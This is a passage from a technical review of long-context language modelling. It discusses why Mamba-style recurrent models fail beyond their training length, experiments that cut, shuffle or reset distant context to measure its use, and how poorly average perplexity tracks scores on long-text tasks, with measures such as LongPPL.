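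These results rule out a simple sliding window. The passkey result is weaker evidence about ordinary reading than the length suggests, because the fine-tuning rewarded only the passkey digits and the rest of the text was a few repeated sentences. A state can hold five digits for a very long time if it has nothing else to store. Chen and colleagues had made the same point about their own best model, which found passkeys in 256,000 tokens after further training on long text. In their experiments, the maximum length at which passkey retrieval stayed accurate grew exponentially with state size, which they explained by noting that more filler adds almost no information.

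### Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

In November 2026, Kamber and Parhi tested the official models of all three versions of Mamba on texts of 131,072 tokens. They report a training length of 2,048 tokens for all of the models, as do Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, but Chen and colleagues report 8,000 for Mamba-2.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Perplexity past 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 130 and 370 million | 300 billion tokens of the Pile | Rises by orders of magnitude at both sizes |
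| Mamba-2 | 130 million to 1.3 billion | 300 billion tokens of the Pile | Rises at all four sizes, by orders of magnitude at 780 million |
| Mamba-3 | 187 million to 1.5 billion | 100 billion tokens of educational web pages | 8% to 12% higher at positions 65,536–131,071 than at 1,024–2,047 |

These curves do not fit well with the explanation that oversized states cause the failure. Both Mamba-1 models failed badly, although their states are about an eighth the size of those in Mamba-2 models with similar parameter counts. Among the Mamba-2 models, the one with 780 million parameters did worst, although the 1.3-billion-parameter model has a state a third larger.

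Mamba-3's loss rises by about 0.08 to 0.11 nats, which Kamber and Parhi say they can't confidently distinguish from noise with only 256 long sequences. The test texts came from the Pile, which the model had not trained on, but that should make prediction harder at every position and so shouldn't change the curve's shape much. The texts were short documents joined together, so even a perfect memory would hardly have made the curve fall.

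It is unclear why Mamba-3 has a better curve, because its developers changed several things at once. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports that the state now uses complex numbers, which lets the model solve artificial tracking tasks that Mamba-2 can't, and that a Mamba-3 with half the state size matches Mamba-2's perplexity. A smaller state would help on Chen and colleagues' account, but halving the state of the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 would lower their threshold only from 62,000 tokens to about 29,000, still far above 2,048.

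Less training doesn't seem to explain it either. The smallest Mamba-3 model was trained on about 27 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for its size, while the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 was trained on only about 12 times.

### Do large learning rates cause the failure?

Kamber and Parhi also studied a model simple enough to analyse exactly, a single recurrent layer with no nonlinear steps:

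hₖ₊₁ = W₁hₖ + W₂yₖ

ŷₖ₊₁ = W₃hₖ₊₁

Here yₖ is the latest observation and ŷₖ₊₁ is the prediction of the next one. An observation from i steps earlier has weight W₃W₁ⁱW₂ in the prediction. The data came from an artificial process whose best possible predictor is known, and the training sequences were 4, 8 or 16 steps long.

The network had 128 state dimensions, enough to store an entire training sequence, so no solution had to lose information. With enough data, all solutions that minimise the training loss put the same weights on everything within the training length, but training doesn't constrain them beyond it. Kamber and Parhi prove that W₁ can have any set of eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state in particular directions) without affecting the training loss. If the state grows by 0.1% per step in one direction, it grows by only 1.6% over 16 steps but about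 22,000-fold over 10,000 steps.

The solution the network reached depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update in training. With rates of 0.016 and 0.017, the errors stayed close to the best possible over sequences of 10,000 steps. Every run with a rate large enough to reach the "edge of stability", where training only just avoids diverging, failed on long sequences, with errors that either settled at a higher level or grew without limit. Among these runs, larger rates produced larger eigenvalues and worse failures.

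Kamber and Parhi take this as an objection to the unexplored-states hypothesis. All their runs had the same training data and ended up behaving identically within the training length, yet some generalised and others didn't, which the training length alone can't explain.

The objection limits the hypothesis more than it refutes it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu say that a model is not guaranteed to do well on states it has never encountered, so some models could still do well by luck or because of how they were trained. Their own results on training duration and learning-rate schedules are consistent with this. It is also unclear how far the linear result applies to Mamba. In Mamba-2, α is always below 1, so old content can't grow by itself as it can in the linear network, and Kamber and Parhi did not train any Mamba models at different learning rates. State passing, by contrast, did repair real language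 models.

### Overfitting to a length

In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) describe the problem more broadly as overfitting to the training length. They trained an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 on 1,024-token sequences. With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the model's loss began to rise almost immediately past the training length. The loss curve was better without weight decay, and much flatter with dropout, which randomly zeroes part of a layer's input during training.

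A 400-million-parameter transformer also got worse on long text as training continued. Weight decay sped up the decline, and dropout slowed it. Unexplored recurrent states can't be the cause here, because transformers have no recurrent state, but other internal values may drift out of range in a similar way.

A test outside language gives some support to this view. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small Mamba models could reconstruct an image of a handwritten character from random 4 × 4-pixel patches. The patches arrived in random order, so later ones were no harder than earlier ones. Reconstruction was best at about twice the largest number of patches used in training. It deteriorated sharply at around four times that number and soon became worse than guessing the average patch. For a model trained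 on up to 1,024 patches, the collapse came when the patches already covered about 98% of the image, so a lack of information does not explain it.

Changing the size of the state did not change where the models collapsed, and Rathjens and colleagues write that they could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' finding. They also showed the models 16,384 patches of one image, followed by 16,384 of another. Halfway through the second image, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches reproduced only the second image, whereas one trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the first. If the oversized-state explanation were right, the model trained on shorter sequences should have been worse at forgetting. These models were tiny, with 16 numbers per token and a default state size of 8, so the results may reveal little about Mamba-2 as a language model. But they show that a recurrent model can collapse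 on long input without an unusually large state.

Telling the model the sequence length in advance improved its reconstructions within the training range but worsened them on longer sequences. Rathjens and colleagues conclude that Mamba learns a way of processing suited to its training lengths, including how quickly it takes in new material, rather than a method that works at any length.

These explanations are compatible. Training doesn't determine how the model behaves on unfamiliar states, the learning rate, weight decay and amount of training affect that behaviour, and slow forgetting can make a state unfamiliar. State passing is the remedy with the most direct evidence, since it changes only the starting state and repairs the loss curve within a hundred training steps.

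### A stable memory can still be a poor one

A flat curve after the repair shows that old text no longer harms the predictions, but not that the model remembers more of it. State passing lowered Effective Remembrance, especially for the most distant tokens. In the gated linear attention model, trained on 512-token sequences, tokens more than 512 positions back had little influence on the prediction after state passing, so the curve was flat largely because the model behaved as if it had a limited context window.

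Dropout experiments by Vasylenko and colleagues show that gains in memory can be uneven. They continued training the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on half a billion tokens with a new form of dropout, then tested it on a simple needle task and on RULER, a collection of artificial tasks that includes finding several facts at once and tracking variables through a text. Both tests are scored out of 100.

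| Text length | Needle, original | Needle, with dropout | RULER, original | RULER, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 38.3 | 50.9 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 100 | 0.4 | 13.3 |
| 32,000 | 0 | 45 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

The original model's needle score collapsed between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the same range in which Chen and colleagues saw passkey retrieval fail. With dropout, the collapse came at a longer length. But the RULER score still fell from 50.9 at 2,000 tokens to 13.3 at 16,000 while the needle score stayed perfect, so the model could keep one conspicuous fact through a long text but not much more.

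Training on longer sequences doesn't remove the gap between loss and recall. In *KDA+*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained purely recurrent models of 1.6 billion parameters on 64,000-token sequences. One, which used the Gated DeltaNet-2 update rule, had a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 7.85 with 8,000-token windows and 7.80 with 64,000-token windows. This curve meets Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's standard, but the model's average RULER score was 15.9% at 32,000 tokens and 13.0% at 64,000, both within the training length. Zhang and colleagues' own design had slightly lower perplexity and scored 17.4% and 16.3% at those lengths.

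A normal loss doesn't guarantee that a model's state is numerically stable. Gated DeltaNet-2 looks up old content along one direction and erases it along a slightly different one, so an update that should shrink the state can enlarge it. Growth of 0.1% per token would multiply the state by about 10²⁸ over 65,536 tokens. Three of eight training runs on sequences of that length failed because of numerical overflow. Another finished with an ordinary loss even though a value in its state had reached 3 × 10³⁶ during training. When Zhang and colleagues replayed one of the failed runs, nearly all of the state's content had collapsed into a single direction well before the overflow, and the training loss had shown little sign of this.

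Average loss is a poor measure of memory in other designs too. *Anchor* reports that in a model that updates weights while reading, switching off the updates in 26 layers made the memory 5.3 times smaller and left perplexity unchanged. Chen and colleagues noticed that many of their Mamba-2 checkpoints had very similar losses but very different passkey scores, and used the passkey scores to choose among them.

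Low recall doesn't mean these states are full, either. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) trained recurrent models directly on recall and found that the number of associations they could retrieve grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state. Ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce the same ability. Fine-tuning on copying enabled a recurrent model that had copied unreliably to reproduce long passages accurately. Changes to the last 20% of ordinary training also improved recall, with the same architecture, state size and number of training tokens.

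## Experiments that cut or scramble the distant text

An experimenter can test directly whether a model uses what it read long ago by deleting, shuffling or replacing the distant text and measuring how much the loss on a target token rises. The target and the K tokens just before it stay the same.

### One token, two contexts

When an experiment deletes the distant text, the rise in loss is the context gain. If a model gives "dawn" a probability of 0.8 with the whole book in view and 0.1 with only the last page, the context gain is ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08 nats.

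Averaged over many texts, the gain g(t) at position t connects two loss curves:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_K(t) − g(t)

where ℓ(t) is the ordinary position-wise loss and ℓ_K(t) is the loss with only the last K tokens in view. The formula separates the two possible causes of a falling curve, easier text and greater use of distant text. Say the loss falls from 2.50 nats at position 10,000 to 2.40 at position 100,000. If the short-context loss falls from 2.52 to 2.42 over the same stretch, the context gain is 0.02 nats at both positions, and the curve fell only because the text got easier.

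Shuffling or replacing the distant text helps identify what the model uses from it. Shuffling keeps the words but destroys the sentences, so it should not hurt a model that only needs to know which words have occurred. Replacing the text with an equally long passage from another book keeps ordinary prose in the context but removes the information about this book's characters and events.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, ran all three tests on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent language model. With only the last 150 tokens of a newspaper text or the last 250 of a Wikipedia article, the model's perplexity was within about 1% of its value with the full history. Shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing it with random text raised the loss. The model apparently kept a rough record of which distant words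 had occurred, but not their order.

### Two long-range models on old books

Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, applied the method to transformers that accepted about 8,000 tokens, a lot at the time. One was the Routing Transformer, which sorts queries and keys into clusters in its top two layers so that a token can attend to distant tokens in its own cluster. Its other 20 layers use only local attention. For comparison, they also tested a Local Transformer, the same network with its clustering heads replaced by local ones.

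The experiments measured perplexity on about 220,000 tokens from the PG-19 validation books, all near the end of the model's input. They left out an annotated edition of *The Canterbury Tales* that the dataset's preprocessing had made unreadable. That book accounted for most of the gap between PG-19's validation and test scores.

The Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of context, and the Local Transformer's curve began to flatten at about 1,000. The gap between the two models was roughly the same at every context length, so most of the Routing Transformer's advantage came from predicting better with nearby text, although it was promoted for its access to distant text.

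Some kinds of token did gain from text beyond 2,000 tokens:

- **Rare tokens**, about 9% of the targets. Their perplexity fell from about 1,200 with 2,000 tokens of context to 1,180 with 5,000, then went back up to 1,200 with still longer contexts. The improvement amounts to 0.017 nats on these tokens, or 0.0015 nats averaged over all targets.
- **Tokens whose last occurrence was more than 2,000 tokens back**, about a tenth of the targets. The Routing Transformer kept improving on them up to 8,000 tokens, while the Local Transformer stopped at 2,000.
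- **Later pieces of words that the tokenizer had split**, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero". These improved up to about 5,000 tokens.

The benefit of distant text also varied by book. Sun and colleagues classified 49 books, of which 30 were non-fiction and 31 were discontinuous, such as magazines and short-story collections. The gains came mostly from fiction and continuous books, for which perplexity kept falling up to about 5,000 tokens of context. An average over PG-19 therefore mixes novels, where distant text helps somewhat, with magazines, where it hardly helps.

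Shuffling up to 6,000 distant tokens had almost no effect on overall perplexity as long as the last 2,000 stayed intact, and even lowered it very slightly. Replacing the distant text with a passage from another book was a little worse than shuffling it. On tokens that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back, both changes raised perplexity, to 172 after shuffling and 174 after replacement. Sun and colleagues also deleted only the distant occurrences of a target word, with random deletions as a control. Deleting the distant occurrences raised the loss on the word if it had no more recent occurrence, and otherwise made no difference. So the model kept some record of individual words from thousands of tokens back, but used it only when the word had not appeared more recently.

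In the novel *Keith of the Border*, the heading "Chapter IV" comes 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of over 22,000. The model had learned to count chapters, which takes more than copying. But if a text has one such token in every 10,000, its mean loss rises by only about 0.001 nats.

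### Which tokens benefit in newer models

By 2024, the average gain from longer context no longer stopped at 2,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues tested three models with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more on their six PG-19 books. They repeatedly doubled the context and counted how many tokens had a lower or higher loss after each doubling. LongLoRA is a model whose developers extended its context window by fine-tuning it with a form of attention that needs less compute.

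| Model | Mean gain, 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | Tokens better / worse | Mean gain, 32,000 to 64,000 tokens | Tokens better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 0.027 nats | 52.6% / 43.7% | 0.009 nats | 39.8% / 35.4% |
| YaRN-7B | 0.026 nats | 55.0% / 45.0% | 0.008 nats | 44.5% / 41.8% |
| LongLoRA-7B | 0.033 nats | 54.6% / 45.3% | 0.009 nats | 45.3% / 41.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a large share of tokens benefits from distant text, whereas human writers rarely refer that far back except for foreshadowing. The counts are weak evidence for this. Any change to the input slightly changes the probability of nearly every token, and if these changes were random, about as many tokens would improve as get worse. In the last doubling, the shares of tokens that improve and get worse differ by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The same figures could arise if the extra text helped a few tokens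 and slightly disturbed the rest.

Nouns and adjectives gained most from the added text, and function words and punctuation generally gained least. In most classes, the first token of a word gained more than the later ones, which makes sense because the later tokens are much easier to predict once the first is known. Repetition had the clearest effect. For each target token, Hu and colleagues took the five-token phrase ending in it and compared the phrase's frequency in the added text with its frequency in the text the model already had. The rank correlation between the ratio of these frequencies and the drop in loss was between 0.31 and 0.53, depending on the model and context length. As with the Routing Transformer, the models seem to have benefited a good deal from copying.

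They also looked at how common each token is in a sample resembling the models' training data. They report that context length affects common tokens less, but only where the added text doesn't change the relative frequency of the phrase. This result is hard to interpret because the correlations in their table are positive, which would normally mean that common tokens change more.

Hu and colleagues also found that the models became more confident with longer contexts, even on tokens they predicted wrongly. They suggest that this overconfidence may partly explain why perplexity falls. But a confident mistake increases the loss more than a hesitant one, so greater confidence lowers the average loss only if the model was previously too unsure of its correct predictions. An experimenter could check this by adding 32,000 tokens from an unrelated book. If the loss fell by as much as it did with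 the original text, the added length would be responsible rather than the content. Hu and colleagues did not include this control.

### The shortest context that suffices

One can also look for the smallest K that is enough, instead of fixing K and measuring the gain. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues did this in *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept only cases in which the model, given the full context, rated the correct next token at least 20 percentage points more likely than any other. Then they showed the model only the last 32 tokens and lengthened this stretch in steps until the model again predicted the correct token by the same margin.

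Most predictions needed only the end of the context. In contexts of up to 7,000 tokens from long documents (government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters), 75% to 80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. In contexts of up to 1,000 tokens, the last 64 tokens were enough for 81% of Llama-3-8B's predictions in news articles and 78% in Wikipedia articles.

The number of predictions that needed a given length of context fell roughly four- to sixfold with each doubling of that length in short documents, but only three- to fourfold in long ones. The pattern was otherwise very similar for stories, mathematics, medical texts and Python code, and for Wikipedia articles in eight languages.

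Much of this result depends on the definition of "enough". The filter removes every token that the model failed to predict confidently with the full context, which excludes many of the hardest tokens. A token also counts as solved once the model picks it by the required margin, even if more context would lower its loss further. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 with 32 tokens of context and 0.95 with 6,000, then 32 tokens count as sufficient, although the remaining text lowers the loss by 0.64 nats.

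Vakilian and colleagues therefore tried a second measure that doesn't require a correct prediction. It measures how much context the model needs before its whole probability distribution is close to the one it produces with the full text.

| Text and context length | Correct token is enough | Whole distribution must be close |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports, up to 96 tokens | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles, up to 64 tokens | 80.5% | 45.4% |
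| Wikipedia, up to 64 tokens | 78.2% | 31.7% |

A short stretch of text is usually enough to pick a token that the model can predict confidently, but well over half of the distributions still change noticeably when the model is given more text. Both measures fit the idea that perplexity mostly reflects local prediction, but they don't cover gains beyond 7,000 tokens.

Results for finer distinctions between token types also vary between studies. Vakilian and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the first and later pieces of words, and found that adjectives and adverbs depended slightly more on distant text than nouns and verbs did. The importance of repetition, which both Sun and Hu found, seems better supported than any ranking by part of speech.

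### Resetting a memory

A model that carries its memory forward allows a different kind of cut. The experimenter lets it read up to some position r, wipes the memory, and lets it read on. A second run continues without the reset. The difference in loss d tokens later is

Δ(d) = loss with reset at position r + d − loss without reset at position r + d

The model has read exactly d tokens since the reset, so Δ(d) is the context gain for K = d. One pair of runs gives the gain for a range of K, though each value comes from a different place in the text.

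*Whole-Piece Training for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to models of piano music. The pieces have up to 32,768 tokens, which stand for events such as pressing a key or waiting. The models read a piece in segments of 1,024 tokens and carry forward the attention keys and values from earlier segments, so their memory grows instead of staying a fixed size. The researchers cleared this memory at about token 8,000 and averaged the rise in loss over 22 equally spaced windows after that point.

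| What the model carries forward | Validation perplexity | Mean rise in loss after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in all 18 layers | 5.98 | 0.0248 nats |
| Full history in all layers, with fewer key-value heads | 6.01 | 0.0312 nats |
| Full history in the shallowest layer, a shorter window in the others | 5.96 | 0.0097 nats |
| Full history in the deepest layer, a shorter window in the others | 6.01 | 0.0088 nats |

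The four models have nearly the same perplexity, but the reset raised the loss about three times as much in the first two, which have full history in every layer, as in the others. Their loss stayed elevated across many later windows, while the loss of the other two soon returned to nearly normal as they took in new music. The third model has the lowest perplexity even though it gains less from older music than the first, so it must be predicting better from recent notes.

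In another test, Yi and colleagues limited the first model to the most recent part of its history. Even with the last 16,000 tokens available, its loss rose near the end of the longest pieces, so music from more than 16,000 tokens back had been helping. They caution that a larger response to the reset shows greater dependence on the old memory, not necessarily a better memory. The immediate jump in loss after a reset also comes partly from losing the last few bars, so the later windows are better evidence of long-range use. Piano music may repeat itself more literally than prose, which would make it a favourable case.

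The same subtraction can show why one model is better than another. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) presents CST, a training method that lowered the loss on tokens sensitive to long context by 0.0239 nats at 32,000 tokens. When the researchers removed everything more than 4,000 tokens back, the improvement on those tokens fell to 0.0092 nats. About 60% of the benefit therefore came from better use of distant text, and the rest from better local prediction.

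Resetting a model's memory can do harm beyond erasing information. In *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), small models read a list of associations and then answered questions about it. Zeroing the first block's memory before the question reduced accuracy to between 0.02% and 3.4% in three training runs, while zeroing the second block's memory left it above 99%, so the associations were stored in the first block's memory. But guessing would have scored about 3.1%, and two of the three runs scored far below that, so the reset did more than remove information in those runs.

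*MemJev* (2026) tests a model that chooses actions from video and has a recurrent memory. Clearing the memory at every decision and rebuilding it from the last eight frames greatly reduced success when the relevant events were long past. The model might have failed simply because it had never had to work that way, so the researchers also trained one without the memory from the start. It succeeded in 38.2% of tests, against 57.3% for the version trained with memory, so the history itself was useful.

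### Side effects and blind spots

Deleting distant text has a similar side effect, because the remaining text may begin in the middle of a sentence. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged that their models had never trained on altered text and that their measured losses were therefore upper bounds. The problem is probably worst for small values of K, such as 32 tokens.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, got around this by training a new model for each alteration. Their models, of the GPT-2 type, read Wikipedia articles in which the older 512 tokens were altered and up to 512 newer ones were intact. They then calculated how much of the benefit of the older text each alteration removed:

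share lost = (loss with altered text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the older text − loss with intact text)

These are the results for targets with 256 to 512 intact tokens before them:

| Change to the older text | Share of its benefit lost |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 31% |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | 55% |
| Replace it with still earlier text from the same article | 69% |
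| Shuffle all the words | 84% |

Word order mattered much more here than in the tests on the LSTM and the Routing Transformer. Text on the same topic was a poor substitute for the right text, so the benefit didn't come only from knowing the topic. Deleting everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs slightly improved the retrained models' predictions, perhaps because the models overfitted less. The same deletion clearly harmed a model trained on normal text, so that harm came from the strange input and not from missing information. However, retraining only shows what a model of this kind can learn to use, not what an existing model does use.

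The method of hiding distant text can also raise the loss. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) planted a four-digit code in up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant filler and asked small models for it. With the filler visible, the median loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B was almost the same as without any filler. When Liu hid the filler from attention but kept the code at its original distance, the loss rose by 1.20 nats and accuracy fell to about 50%. An experimenter who compared only the losses with the filler visible and hidden would have wrongly concluded that the filler was valuable. Liu attributes the damage to the long gap in positions, which did not occur in the model's training. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Keeping only one continuous stretch of recent text avoids such a gap, but also keeping the opening tokens creates one unless the experimenter renumbers the positions,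 as StreamingLLM does.

Replacement avoids the gap but may introduce misleading text. In Liu's tests at 32,000 tokens, filler raised the median loss by 4.76 nats when it consisted of similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same item. Deletion, by contrast, can remove misleading text along with helpful text. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared ordinary truncation with truncation that removes only irrelevant material, using recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two methods sometimes led to opposite conclusions about whether less context helps. A context gain near zero can therefore result from a real benefit offset by an equally large harm.

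Because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can hide a large benefit on very few of them. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that restoring a few well-chosen distant tokens recovered nearly all the benefit of the full context, though in contexts of only about 128 tokens. Gains on single tokens are noisy, but some methods use them. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025), for example, gives tokens with large gains more weight in training.

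The context gain depends on the model as much as on the text. According to the short history in *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), the benefit of extra context levelled off at about 200 tokens for LSTMs, at 1,000 to 2,000 for early long-range transformers and at around 10,000 for a later large model, while Code Llama improved with up to 100,000 tokens of code. The long-range structure in books did not increase over those years, so a gain of zero beyond some distance may only mean that the model can't use text that far back.

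An experimenter can test whether a model is able to use distant text by planting something there that is certain to help. Sun and colleagues pasted an exact copy of the target passage into the earlier text. Both of their models predicted the passage almost perfectly when the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but got no benefit from it when it was more than 2,000 tokens back. The models' flat perplexity curves beyond 2,000 tokens are therefore poor evidence about how much distant text could help a reader of old novels.

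## Does perplexity track scores on long-text tasks?

If perplexity on long texts measured how well models use those texts, models with lower perplexity should also answer questions about them better. Researchers began to check this in 2023, when many new methods for extending context windows relied on perplexity as evidence. Yen, Gao and colleagues point out in *HELMET* (2024) that most long-text benchmarks only suit models that have learned to follow instructions, so developers of raw pretrained models had to use perplexity or artificial tests such as finding a planted fact.

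### Lower perplexity, worse retrieval

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2023), in *Giraffe*, fine-tuned several copies of LLaMA-13B, which has a training length of 2,048 tokens, on 4,096-token samples from RedPajama, an open training corpus. The copies differed in how they encoded position. Two used position interpolation, which divided every position by 4 in one copy and by 16 in the other. Another used the researchers' own method, the truncated basis, which leaves the fast-rotating pairs unchanged, stops the slowest ones and gives all the pairs in between the same low speed.

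Pal and colleagues measured perplexity by scoring 256 tokens of held-out text with different amounts of the preceding text. They also gave the models three tasks. In the retrieval task, the prompt lists many lines, each pairing a random label with a number, and the model has to give the number for one label. In the other two tasks, the model answers a question about a Wikipedia article. One of these uses only questions with numerical answers, and the researchers changed the answer throughout the article so that a model could not rely on what it had learned in training.

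| | Interpolation, factor 4 | Interpolation, factor 16 | Truncated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 512 tokens | 4.06 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Perplexity, 4,000 tokens | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.46 |
| Perplexity, 8,000 tokens | 3.79 | 3.97 | 3.78 |
| Retrieval, 4,200 tokens | 56% | 56% | 18% |
| Retrieval, 7,100 tokens | 36% | 40% | 4% |
| Altered numbers, 3,800 tokens | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| Altered numbers, 7,500 tokens | 62% | 70% | 46% |
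| Free-form questions, 3,800 tokens | 49% | 44% | 55% |
| Free-form questions, 7,600 tokens | 46% | 45% | 36% |

The truncated-basis model had the lowest perplexity at all three lengths, but it did worst on every task at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens and was already far behind on retrieval at 4,200. All the retrieval scores are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 prompts per length. With that many prompts, the gap between 4% and 36% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 36% and 40% could easily be. Another table in *Giraffe* gives higher retrieval scores, 86% and 64%, for what seems to be the same factor-4 model, which would make the truncated basis look even worse.

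But the mismatch is smaller than it first appears. At 8,000 tokens, the truncated basis had a perplexity only 0.01 lower than factor 4's, and at 3,800 tokens it answered questions at least as well as the other two models.

The truncated-basis model was also better at predicting text with very little context, with a loss already 0.07 nats lower than that of the other two at 512 tokens. The ranking changes if each model is compared with its own score at 512 tokens. With 8,000 tokens of context, loss had fallen by 0.069 nats for factor 4, 0.020 for factor 16 and only 0.003 for the truncated basis, so the model that did worst on the tasks had also gained least from the longer text. This comparison is less useful at 4,000 tokens, where the three gains were close (0.104, 0.101 and 0.091 nats) although one model found 18% of the numbers and the others 56%.

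Perplexity did detect complete failure. The factor-4 and truncated-basis models scored zero on all three tasks at about 16,000 tokens, and their perplexities at 16,000 were around 15,000. The factor-16 model got worse more gradually. Its perplexity rose to 5.43 at 16,000 tokens, 8.73 at 24,000 and 98 at 32,000, and Pal and colleagues say that its perplexity and accuracy agreed well. But the agreement depended on the task. The model's retrieval score had fallen to 10% by 16,000 tokens, but at 15,000 it still answered 68% of the altered-number questions correctly, almost the same share as at 2,000.

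Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, compared the perplexity of three models with long context windows with their results on tasks such as question answering and summarisation. The two did not match on most of the tasks, but three models are too few to establish that they are unrelated, since there are only six ways to rank three models. A more informative result is that Llama 2, which has a window of only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of the long-window models. It was presumably given only recent text, because it breaks down when the input exceeds its window. The researchers conclude that perplexity may mostly reflect how well a model handles local information. They think this also explains why ALiBi, which concentrates attention on nearby tokens, keeps perplexity low on long texts.

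### How an average dilutes a large failure

The usual explanation for these results is dilution. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a book depend on distant text, and that model B's loss on each of them is 4 nats higher than model A's. On the other 99%, the two models do equally well. The difference in mean loss is then

0.01 × 4 = 0.04 nats

Suppose model B matches model A except on the 1% of tokens that give specific details from the text, where B's loss is 4 nats higher. If A's mean loss is 2.5 nats, its perplexity is 12.2 and B's is 12.7. Yet when A gives the right token for one of those details a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.016. If asked about the details, A would nearly always answer correctly and B almost never would.

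The ranking can even reverse. If B predicts each of the remaining tokens better by 0.05 nats, its mean loss falls to 2.49 nats and its perplexity to 12.1. B then has the lower perplexity even though it still can't recall the details. An advantage of 0.05 nats on ordinary tokens is realistic, since the truncated-basis model in *Giraffe* had a larger one at 512 tokens.

Averaging dilutes the important differences only if they are concentrated in a few tokens. Hu and colleagues found that a large share of tokens benefit from longer contexts, but they counted improvements of any size, so the important ones could still be few. Whether dilution matters also depends on what the model is for. If it is meant to continue a novel in the author's style, slight improvements on many tokens may be what the user needs, and the average measures those reasonably well. Finding a clause in a contract depends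 on very few tokens, so dilution matters more there.

An evaluator can still detect a difference of 0.04 nats by scoring two models on the same large body of text. But models differ in many other ways, which can easily change the loss by more than that.

### LongPPL

Fang and colleagues tried to get rid of dilution by calculating perplexity only on tokens that need distant text. They introduced their measure, LongPPL, in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024). A separate model, the evaluator, first reads each document and picks out what they call key tokens. A token has to pass two tests:

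ln p₀(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) − ln p₀(xᵢ | the last 4,096 tokens) > 2

ln p₀(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) > −2

Here p₀ is the evaluator's probability. The left side of the first test is the evaluator's context gain, so the token must be at least 7.4 times as likely given the full text as given only the recent text. The second test requires the evaluator to give the token a probability of at least 13.5% when it has the full text. Without the second test, the selection would include a token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a gain of 4.6 nats, even though the token was still very unlikely.

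The word "dawn" in the earlier example would just qualify, with a gain of 2.08 nats. A token whose probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9 would gain only 0.59 nats, so it would not qualify.

The model under test then gets a score based on the key tokens alone:

LongPPL = exp( −(1/k) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

where the sum covers the k key tokens and p is the tested model's probability. In the dilution example, if model A had a mean loss of 0.5 nats on these tokens and B had 4.5, their LongPPL scores would be 1.6 and 90.

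The evaluator has to be good at using long text. A model that ignored everything beyond the last 4,096 tokens would have a gain of zero everywhere, so it would find no key tokens if it chose its own. Using a single evaluator also ensures that all the models are tested on the same parts of the text. Fang and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with a window of 128,000 tokens, to select key tokens in 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens.

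They then compared the scores of nine models with their results on three benchmarks, again with up to about 32,000 tokens of text. LongBench includes tasks such as question answering and summarisation. In the version of LongEval used here, the model must retrieve one entry from a list of 1,350 lines. RULER is the collection of artificial tasks on which dropout improved Mamba-2's scores. The table gives Pearson correlations, which would be −1 if benchmark scores fell in a perfectly straight line as perplexity rose.

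| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL with soft weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

A chart in the same version gives slightly different LongBench figures from the table, −0.18 for ordinary perplexity and −0.96 for LongPPL. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, also reports −0.96. On LongEval and RULER, models with higher (worse) perplexity tended to score a little better.

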